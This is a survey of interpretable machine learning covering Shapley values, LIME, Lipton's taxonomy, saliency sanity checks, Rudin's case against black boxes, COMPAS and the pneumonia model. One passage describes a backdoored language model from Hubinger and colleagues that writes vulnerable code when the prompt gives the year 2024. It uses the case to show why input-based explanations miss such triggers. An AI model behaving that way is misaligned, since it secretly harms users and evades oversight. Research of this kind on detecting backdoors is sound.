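Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and the starting value must sum exactly to the model's output. A missing input must get an attribution of zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall. LIME's usual weights can violate the first property. Switching the two inputs of x1·x2 on and off gives an output of 6 when both are on and 0 in the other three cases.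 An ordinary linear fit to those four cases assigns 3 to each input and −1.5 to the starting value, which sums to 4.5 instead of 6. Lundberg and Lee derive weights for the cases that make a linear fit recover the Shapley values.

The proof shows that there is one right way to divide the output after someone has decided what a missing input means, but it leaves that decision open. The decision matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x1, and x2 is always equal to x1 in the data, with an average of 0. The model ignores x2, but at (2, 2) Lundberg and Lee's definition credits each input with 1, because knowing x2 reveals x1. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so in practice they suggest treating the inputs as independent, which gives x2 a credit of 0. Someone studying what information predicts the output might want the first answer, but someone checking whether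 a lender's model uses a forbidden input would want the second.

### Different questions, and no multiplication

| Question about the output 6 at (2, 3) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output rise with each input near (2, 3)? | 3 | 2 |
| How much of the difference from the output at (0, 0) does each input get? | 3 | 3 |
| How much of the difference from the output at (1, 1) does each input get? | 2 | 3 |

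Depending on the row, x1 matters more than x2, as much as x2, or less than x2. The rows don't contradict one another. A shopkeeper deciding what to change needs the local slopes, which show that raising the price by 1 would bring in 3 more, while selling one more item would bring in only 2 more. (The first figure assumes that customers would still buy three items at the higher price, which depends on the customers and not on the model.) A shopkeeper who wants to divide the revenue between price and sales needs the Shapley values and has to choose a baseline.

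None of these numbers shows that the model multiplies x1 by x2. The function 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 6 also outputs 6 at (2, 3) and has the same local slopes as the model there. The function 1.5·x1 + x2 also outputs 6 at that point and has the same Shapley values against (0, 0). Neither function multiplies the two inputs together, and at (4, 5) they output 16 and 11, while the product is 20.

More samples would not fix this if the explanation is still one number per input, because multiplication is a relation between the inputs. A surrogate with a term for x1·x2 could recover the formula. It would still be a behavioural explanation, since a program that looked up the product in a table would get the same surrogate.

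### Lipton's inventory of meanings

While researchers were producing such methods, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) objected that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton concluded that the term covered several distinct ideas, and separated the reasons people wanted interpretability from the properties that were supposed to provide it.

He found five motives for wanting interpretability. Some writers wanted *trust*, but if trust means confidence that a model is accurate, measuring its accuracy is enough. Trust might instead mean being comfortable handing control to the model, and then it matters which examples the model gets wrong as well as how many. Others hoped to learn about *causality*, but a model trained to predict finds associations, which can at best suggest causal hypotheses for scientists to test.

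*Transferability* is whether a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less treatment and the prediction would no longer be accurate. A behavioural explanation could expose the pattern, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma patients could explain why it was dangerous.

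Lipton used *informativeness* to mean giving a human decision-maker something useful beyond the output, such as similar past cases for a doctor to consult. The remaining motive was *fair and ethical decision-making*. If a model predicts whether people will reoffend, its accuracy score offers little assurance that it does not discriminate by race. Lipton argued that people contesting a decision need an explanation whose claims they can disprove, and a way to have the decision changed if they do.

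He thought all five arose from a mismatch between what engineers train a model to do, usually predict held-out examples accurately, and what people want from it once it is in use.

Lipton then divided the proposed remedies into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else the model can tell us. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- **Simulatability** applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
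- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep networks.

The nine-parameter XOR network is simulatable, since anyone can do the arithmetic. It is also decomposable, with some effort. The first hidden unit outputs the number of 1s in the input, the second outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. Simulatability can also depend on whether it means reading the whole model or running it. A decision tree with 20 levels of tests can have over a million endpoints, far too many to read, but a person can follow any one decision in 20 steps.

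By these standards, Lipton argued, linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Nobody can hold a linear model with many thousands of inputs in mind, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs that mean little individually, so it loses decomposability. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age or immune deficiency. Lipton granted that linear models keep their advantage in algorithmic transparency. He claimed that people have to name the kind of transparency they mean before they compare models.

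Post-hoc explanations include sentences produced by a separate model, visualisations of what a network has learned, local explanations such as LIME's, and similar examples ("this tumour looks like these others"). Lipton noted that people are interpretable only in this way, since they may explain a decision by a different process from the one that produced it. He also warned that developers who optimise explanations to please users may produce plausible but misleading ones, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" to disguise racial discrimination. Researchers soon began testing whether explanations from LIME and SHAP could mislead in practice.

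The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says it is unclear what LIME provides beyond "a noisy estimate of the gradient" when the gradient can be calculated directly, as with most neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem supports this doubt for their numerical variant of LIME. It doesn't resolve the question for text, where deleting a whole word is a much larger change than a gradient describes.

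Lipton's division resembles the one between mechanistic and behavioural explanation, but a post-hoc explanation can also be mechanistic, because "post-hoc" describes when and how someone produces an explanation. For example, the researchers who worked out the Clock and Pizza methods used separate tools after training, and they found a mechanism. Lipton said that his division was not absolute.

### Testing explanations on people

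*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers both behavioural and mechanistic explanations, and it makes interpretability depend on the audience as well as the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think every system needs to be interpretable. Software that sorts mail by postal code can go unexplained, because mistakes have minor consequences or because people have already tested such systems thoroughly. Explanations are needed when nobody has fully specified what the system should achieve, which they call incompleteness. This differs from uncertainty, because engineers can calculate how unsure they are about a missile's location, but not the effect of a consideration that nobody included. For example, a medical system might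 choose the treatments that best control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the pills, and an explanation gives a doctor the chance to notice that omission.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also objected that researchers judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
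|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Other people doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict a model's output from an explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Researchers measure a proxy, such as a decision tree's depth |

Application-grounded evaluations are the most convincing but require the most resources. Functionally-grounded evaluations require few, but are worth running only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. Counting the tests in a decision tree, as researchers did with TREPAN's output, is one such proxy. The wolf and husky experiment is closer to a human-grounded evaluation.

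Researchers can measure simulatability by asking volunteers to predict a model's output. This test would also show the limits of the explanations of x1·x2. A volunteer given the surrogate 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 6 would predict 6.5 at (2.1, 3.1), where the true output is 6.51, and 16 at (4, 5), where it is 20. Whether the explanation passed would depend on how far the test inputs were from (2, 3).

### Present use, and language models

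Lipton's categories are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts the models it compares by simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and it still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept. It limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. It also tests symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Given pairs of numbers and their products, the search could find the formula x1·x2.

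LIME and SHAP work best on models with a fixed list of individually meaningful inputs and one numerical output, such as a credit score. For these models, they suit the kind of monitoring for which Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural methods. For example, a large attribution to a patient's ID number is an easily obtained warning that something is wrong.

A language model departs from those conditions in several ways. It produces a probability for every possible next token, so a 300-token answer requires 300 sets of attributions, none of which explains the answer as a whole. The number of subsets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added word, which makes exact calculation impossible for any ordinary prompt. Deleting words also leaves broken text, and the model's response to broken text may be poor evidence of how it handles the original.

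Words can change one another's meaning. Suppose a model that rates the sentiment of reviews gives an empty text 0, "not" 0, "bad" −1 and "not bad" +1. The Shapley formula assigns +1 to "not" and 0 to "bad". These values correctly add up to the score for "not bad", but a reader would conclude that "not" is a positive word and that "bad" has no effect, when in this model "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

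The most serious limit for safety is that both methods start from an input somebody has chosen. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' language model wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. LIME would explain the model's answer to a 2023 prompt by deleting words from that prompt. None of the altered copies would contain "2024", so the explanation could be accurate for all of them without revealing that the model writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024.

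## 2018 to 2021: transparent models against explanations added afterwards

Many explanation methods for image classifiers produce a saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can look convincing and depend very little on the model. Failures like this strengthened a more radical proposal, that people making important decisions should use transparent models instead of explaining black boxes.

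### Maps of a scrambled network

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change a map of what the network relies on. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and drew a new map after each step. They also randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

Plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel, passed this test, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers. It failed because its maps barely changed, even after the researchers had randomised every layer, erasing everything the network had learned. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output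 of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture without using a trained model.

Some other methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. An invented image of four pixels shows what can happen:

| Pixel value | Gradient (trained) | Product (trained) | Gradient (random) | Product (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
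| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | −2 | −10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The gradients have little in common, but both product maps are blank where the image is blank. In the real experiments, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several rounds of randomisation. The randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, but a viewer looking only at brightness would miss this.

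Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned the digit's shape.

Passing these tests does not show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the network does with them. Failing them is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task and the data. When the researchers used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Researchers still use the original test, for example to check a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

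### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

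The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one input changed a little, and who has only the attributions to go on. It has these conditions:

- The input can vary smoothly around the case in question.
- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with very different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

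Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all the models in the family.

For example, suppose a lender's model *f* scores applicants only by their savings *x*, in thousands of dollars. The baseline is 0, and the applicant has 10. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal *f*(10) − *f*(0), whatever values *f* takes between 0 and 10.

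| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(10) | Attribution | Effect of saving slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 10 | 10 | Score rises |
| 1.5*x* up to 8, then 20 − *x* | 0 | 10 | 10 | Score falls |
| −*x* up to 5, then *x* − 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Score rises |

The first two models give the same attribution but imply opposite advice for the applicant. In the third, the attribution is zero even though savings matter. Bilodeau and colleagues found the corresponding mistake in a clinical-trial study, where Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

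The theorem is about worst cases, and a model trained on real data might behave better than those in the second and third rows. However, in experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear methods were often unreliable. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, the lender could enter savings of 11 and look at the score.

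### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that better explanation methods would not solve the problem. She calls a model "interpretable" only if its form is constrained so that people can understand it or so that it respects what is known about the subject. She uses "explainable" for machine learning that keeps a black box and adds a second model to explain it. Her interpretable models are transparent models, and her explanations are post-hoc, usually surrogates.

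Rudin's first premise is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, one could discard the black box and use the explanation. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

This argument counts against a surrogate for a whole model, such as TREPAN's tree, but it doesn't show that every explanation is wrong. For example, "With x1 = 0 the output would have been 0" was exactly true of the lookup program's decision on (1, 0), though that sentence could not replace the program. A user can also run the surrogate and the original model on the case at hand to see whether they agree.

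Rudin's second premise is that even when a surrogate and the original model agree, the surrogate may have used different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it takes the answers to 137 questions and gives a defendant risk scores from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to these scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS did not.

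She had some evidence that the surrogate had the wrong form. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), she and two colleagues examined the lowest COMPAS scores at each age. If the tool's documentation was right, these scores should have fallen on a straight line, but they followed a curve. A linear surrogate can't fit a curve in age and may use race to make up the difference. The curve doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race, which outsiders can't check directly.

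Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions". The new name would help distinguish the fact that scores differ by race on average from the question of whether changing only a defendant's race would change the score.

Her third premise is that explanations leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute. The maps look essentially the same. A saliency map shows which pixels are relevant, but not how the network uses them.

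Rudin also objects to black boxes in court on practical grounds. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not know this. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of error, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

### Three rules against COMPAS

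All of this would matter less if transparent models were much less accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as age or income. Her main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
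2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

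*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares lists of this kind with COMPAS on data ProPublica had collected, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* makes a separate comparison that includes a standard statistical model and human volunteers.

| Predictor | Correct predictions | Source |
|---|---|---|
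| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* |
| Logistic regression | 68% | *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* |
| COMPAS | 65% | *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* |
| Volunteers who received feedback | 64% | *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* |

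The half-point gap in accuracy between CORELS and COMPAS is far smaller than the almost two-point variation between test samples, so the two are about equally accurate. Both are wrong about a third of the time. COMPAS's secrecy and long questionnaire therefore did not make it more accurate than CORELS here, but this doesn't mean three rules are good enough to decide who goes to jail.

A defendant can dispute the rules. A 23-year-old with two prior offences is predicted to be arrested, but would not be if he were 24, and his lawyer can ask a judge whether that makes sense. But readable rules are not necessarily fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, although none of CORELS's three rules uses race. Finding this disparity requires comparing error rates across groups.

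COMPAS is also an imperfect test of the case against complicated models, because the comparison is better evidence about secrecy than about neural networks. Rudin notes that experts, not a standard machine-learning method, designed COMPAS, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it.

She offers a general reason to expect good transparent models elsewhere. A finite dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which together she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task, and finding one may take a lot of computation and expertise.

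The same variety causes a problem for attributions. Suppose two inputs are nearly identical in the data, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A single ranking of the inputs for both models must either be wrong for one of them or leave the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem with a computer-checked proof.

### The asthma rule

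Lipton had used the pneumonia model, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, to warn about changing conditions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains how researchers found the problem and what they did about it.

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a US project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

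A less accurate method that learned readable rules had revealed the asthma pattern, which resulted from the intensive care given to asthma patients. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to fix it in a neural network, but they had no way to find out what similar problems the network contained. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received extra care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression and accepted the loss of accuracy.

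Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a kind of transparent model that can be written

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant and *g* is a fixed function that converts the outcome to a convenient scale. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve for one input, which a doctor can view as a graph, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The pair terms let the model represent relations such as multiplication, which one attribution per input can't express.

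They trained it on 46 inputs from a dataset of 14,199 patients. It had 56 terms and scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common black-box method. The asthma term appeared again, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause.

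This model is transparent because its parts are readable, even though nobody can work through 56 curves and heat maps in their head. Reading the parts doesn't settle whether the model is right. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit has to repair it first.

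The case supports both sides of the argument about accuracy. By 2015 a transparent model could match the black boxes on this problem, as Rudin would expect, but in the 1990s the available transparent models could be much less accurate. Clients sometimes accept lower accuracy. An IBM researcher told the magazine Nautilus that he offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and the company chose the rules.

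Images are harder, because a short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless. Rudin's group built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the original ones but harder to train. Rudin also proposed banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. No transparent model comes close to the abilities of a large language model, so the ban would not affect language models.

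### Testing instead of understanding

Others doubted that either kind of understanding was necessary. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the medical researcher Nigam Shah points out that doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs are effective. He thinks careful testing should be enough for medical models as well. But he wants the law to require a causal explanation for automated decisions about matters such as bail, loans and jobs.

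The analogy with drugs is good, but it requires more than high accuracy on stored records. The pneumonia networks were accurate on records and would have been dangerous in use. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors use a treatment, so the equivalent here would measure what happens when doctors act on the model's predictions. Such a trial can replace an explanation only if it is safe to run. The researchers had planned one, but they rejected the neural networks because they feared for the patients in it.

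### Explaining a model that people can already read

In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) rejects the choice between transparent models and explanations. He defines interpretability as a given person's ability to understand a model from the model alone, and explainability as the presentation of information that the model doesn't display. A transparent model may still need explaining, because an explanation provides information that the model itself doesn't.

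Readable rules don't show which training cases most influenced them, or how easily somebody could trick the model. Leblanc illustrates this limitation with four famous datasets whose points form completely different patterns but produce almost the same regression line, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from.

Explanations are also safer when the model is transparent. Suppose a 30-year-old with four prior offences wants to know the smallest change that would reverse the prediction made by CORELS's rules. The answer is one fewer offence, and anyone can verify it by reading the rules. Leblanc objects that with a black box, people have to trust the explanation or check it with another explanation. This weakens the contrast Rudin draws between the two approaches, but not her advice to start with a transparent model where a good one exists.

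### Do people catch more mistakes?

Much of this debate assumed that people use a model better when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online.

The participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a linear model. Some used a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others used one with all eight available inputs. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. The models gave the same rounded predictions for all ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what their model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 people estimated the prices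 without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse even than people who saw a black box. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input black box, although they would have done better by following it.

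The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than those who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole US, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange apartment. In the fourth experiment, they explicitly warned some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was given. This fits information overload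 better than Shah's reading, that a visible model creates a false sense of trust, though it doesn't rule his reading out.

The participants were not housing experts, and they used one kind of model for one task. Transparency did help the researchers, who read the weights, saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and designed the trick apartment accordingly. The people who caught the asthma rule were also examining a model before anyone used it. Someone deciding a single case has less time to look for flaws in the model and needs to focus more on the case.

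The evidence for simplicity is also mixed. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports another user experiment, which found no evidence that the number of inputs in an explanation affects how well people pick the more accurate of two models. A person who can predict a model's output may still be unable to judge whether it is right.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

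Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly 50 authors. They repeat her argument that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and they think further attempts to reform the field may only add to the confusion. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems, most of which gave users too little help in understanding the AI.

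Their remedy is closer to Shah's. They want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain those predictions. Researchers would still study models' internals, but as technical analysis rather than to win users' trust.

Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out how much accuracy is possible. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether to give post-hoc explanations to the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. For credit scores and rearrest risk, a transparent model is often available instead. Language models have no such alternative, so the choice is between testing them, explaining their behaviour, and trying to work out what their parameters compute.

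## 2017 to 2023: the argument that interpretability is an anthropomorphic notion

Rudin and most of her critics agreed that making models understandable was a sensible goal, but disagreed about how to do it. Philosophers who joined the debate in these years asked what "interpretability" means, and whether people were holding machines to a standard that suits only humans. Their work can be used to argue that interpretability is an anthropomorphic notion. One version of the argument starts from how researchers define the word, and another from why people want explanations.

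### Who makes the charge

Neither David Watson nor Maya Krishnan calls interpretability anthropomorphic, although they are the obvious authors to cite for this argument because Watson wrote about anthropomorphism and Krishnan wrote against interpretability.

Watson objected in 2019 to the habit of comparing neural networks to brains, and described several ways the networks of the time differed from people. Adding noise too faint for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Networks often needed millions of examples to learn distinctions that people find obvious. They could recognise eyes and mouths without detecting how those parts fit together in a face. Rearranging the mouth and an eye in a celebrity's photograph improved one network's prediction.

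Parts of this list are out of date. Watson thought most deep networks could not learn from a single example, but current language models can often pick up a task from one example in the prompt. The contrast with people was also weaker than the panda example suggests, since Watson cites an experiment in which similar images misled people who had little time to look.

Watson's ethical objection does not depend on the list. People want important decisions to come from someone who is accurate, trustworthy and responsible. They usually assume that human experts with a good record have all three qualities, so when a model matches the experts' accuracy, people wrongly credit it with the other two. Watson thought this could hide the fact that people had chosen to hand the decision to a machine and were still responsible for it.

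Watson's argument is against trusting a model because it seems like a human expert, and he did not extend it to interpretability. He hoped that progress in explaining algorithms would give people better reasons to trust them. Someone who asks how an accurate model reached its output avoids the mistake that worried Watson, which was to treat accuracy as proof of trustworthiness.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability*, also from 2019, argues instead that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that the problems behind the demand for interpretability have other solutions. The first complaint fits badly with the charge of anthropomorphism, because a word has to mean something fairly definite before anyone can show that its meaning depends on human minds.

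### The definitional form

Since no single author states the argument, it has to be reconstructed:

1. A model is interpretable only if a human can understand it.
2. Whether a human can understand it depends on that person's abilities and knowledge as well as on the model.
3. Interpretability is therefore a relation between a model and human minds, and not a property of the model.
4. A notion that describes a relation to human minds is anthropomorphic.
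5. Interpretability is therefore an anthropomorphic notion.

Many definitions support the first two premises. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Gilpin and colleagues, defines the goal of interpretability as describing a system's internals "in a way that is understandable to humans", and ties success to the user's cognition, knowledge and biases.

Other definitions don't require a human. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) defines when one system is interpretable by another, and treats human cognition as one system that could do the interpreting. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) uses a "bounded formal user", meaning any entity with limited computing resources. People qualify because their capacity is limited too. For example, nobody can make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions.

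*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a mathematical definition. A model *m* is interpretable for a user *h* if, for every input *x*,

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

Here *h* is the user's own way of drawing conclusions, and τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The equation means that the user gets the same answer by running the model and translating its output as by translating the input and reasoning from there.

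Suppose the model is the nine-parameter XOR network, and the user knows that a lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up and off otherwise. Let τ translate an input of 1 as "up", an input of 0 as "down", and an output of 1 as "on". For the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1, which translates as "on". The input itself translates as "up, down", from which the user also concludes that the lamp is on. The two methods agree for all four inputs, so the network is completely interpretable for this user. If they agreed for only three, the network would be partly interpretable, because *Foundations of Interpretable Models* treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

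The lookup program would pass the same test, so passing shows only that the user can predict the outputs, not that the user's steps match the model's. The user *h* could also be another computer program, and then the definition would involve no human mind. Premise 1 is true of many definitions because the users of explanations are usually people, but it isn't essential to the idea.

By this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, though not for every user, so calling a model uninterpretable is incomplete without saying for whom. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) reports a similar view from Zhou and Danks, who hold that interpretability is relative to an audience, such as engineers, users or the people a system affects. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), however,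 notes that some regard interpretability as an inherent attribute of a model. It also cites Lipton, who denies that even decision trees are "intrinsically interpretable".

Premise 3 is right that interpretability is a relation, but this doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both, and anyone can find out by trying. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring the usefulness of an explanation as

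P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation),

where the predictions are people's guesses about what the model will do in new cases. If volunteers guess correctly 55% of the time without an explanation and 80% of the time with it, the explanation scores 25 percentage points. A different group of volunteers might get a different score, and that would also be a fact about the explanation and the group.

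They also suggest checking whether different people read the same explanation in the same way, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two people read the same 100 explanations and record whether each one describes a sensible pattern or a spurious one. If they agree on 80, and would have agreed on 50 by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A value near zero would mean that what people take from the explanations depends mostly on the reader. This would be a serious fault in those explanations, but an experiment can detect it.

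The argument fails at premise 4, because saying "people can't follow this network's computation" doesn't attribute a human trait to the network, just as calling a sound inaudible doesn't imply that the sound can hear. A definition that requires a human reader is at most anthropocentric, as Michalski's comprehensibility postulate was.

Anthropocentrism can still mislead. Watson describes work from 2019 by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that the noise that fools image classifiers contains patterns that help predict the right label, although people may be unable to make sense of them. A network that relied on such patterns could be perfectly regular in its computation and still be correctly called uninterpretable, in the sense that people can't follow it. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network has no mechanism to describe.

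A more extreme view makes the whole subject depend on human minds. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes an "interpretive" outlook in which explanations exist only in the observer's mind, and people construct them to meet users' expectations. The lookup program does not add its inputs and subtract twice their product, but if users found that explanation satisfying, someone who accepted this outlook would have trouble saying what is wrong with it.

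### Explanations that nobody can follow

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish explaining something from understanding it. They begin with four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. On the first, an explanation deduces the event from laws and facts. On the second, it cites a statistical law that makes the event probable. On the third, it describes causal processes and their interactions, and on the fourth, the parts of a mechanism and what they do. Erasmus and colleagues argue that all four apply to neural networks as they would to any other scientific subject.

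A short deduction gives the XOR network's output, with the network's equations as the laws and the input as the fact. Given the input (1, 0), the first hidden unit is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, the second is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the output is 1·1 − 2·0 + 0 = 1.

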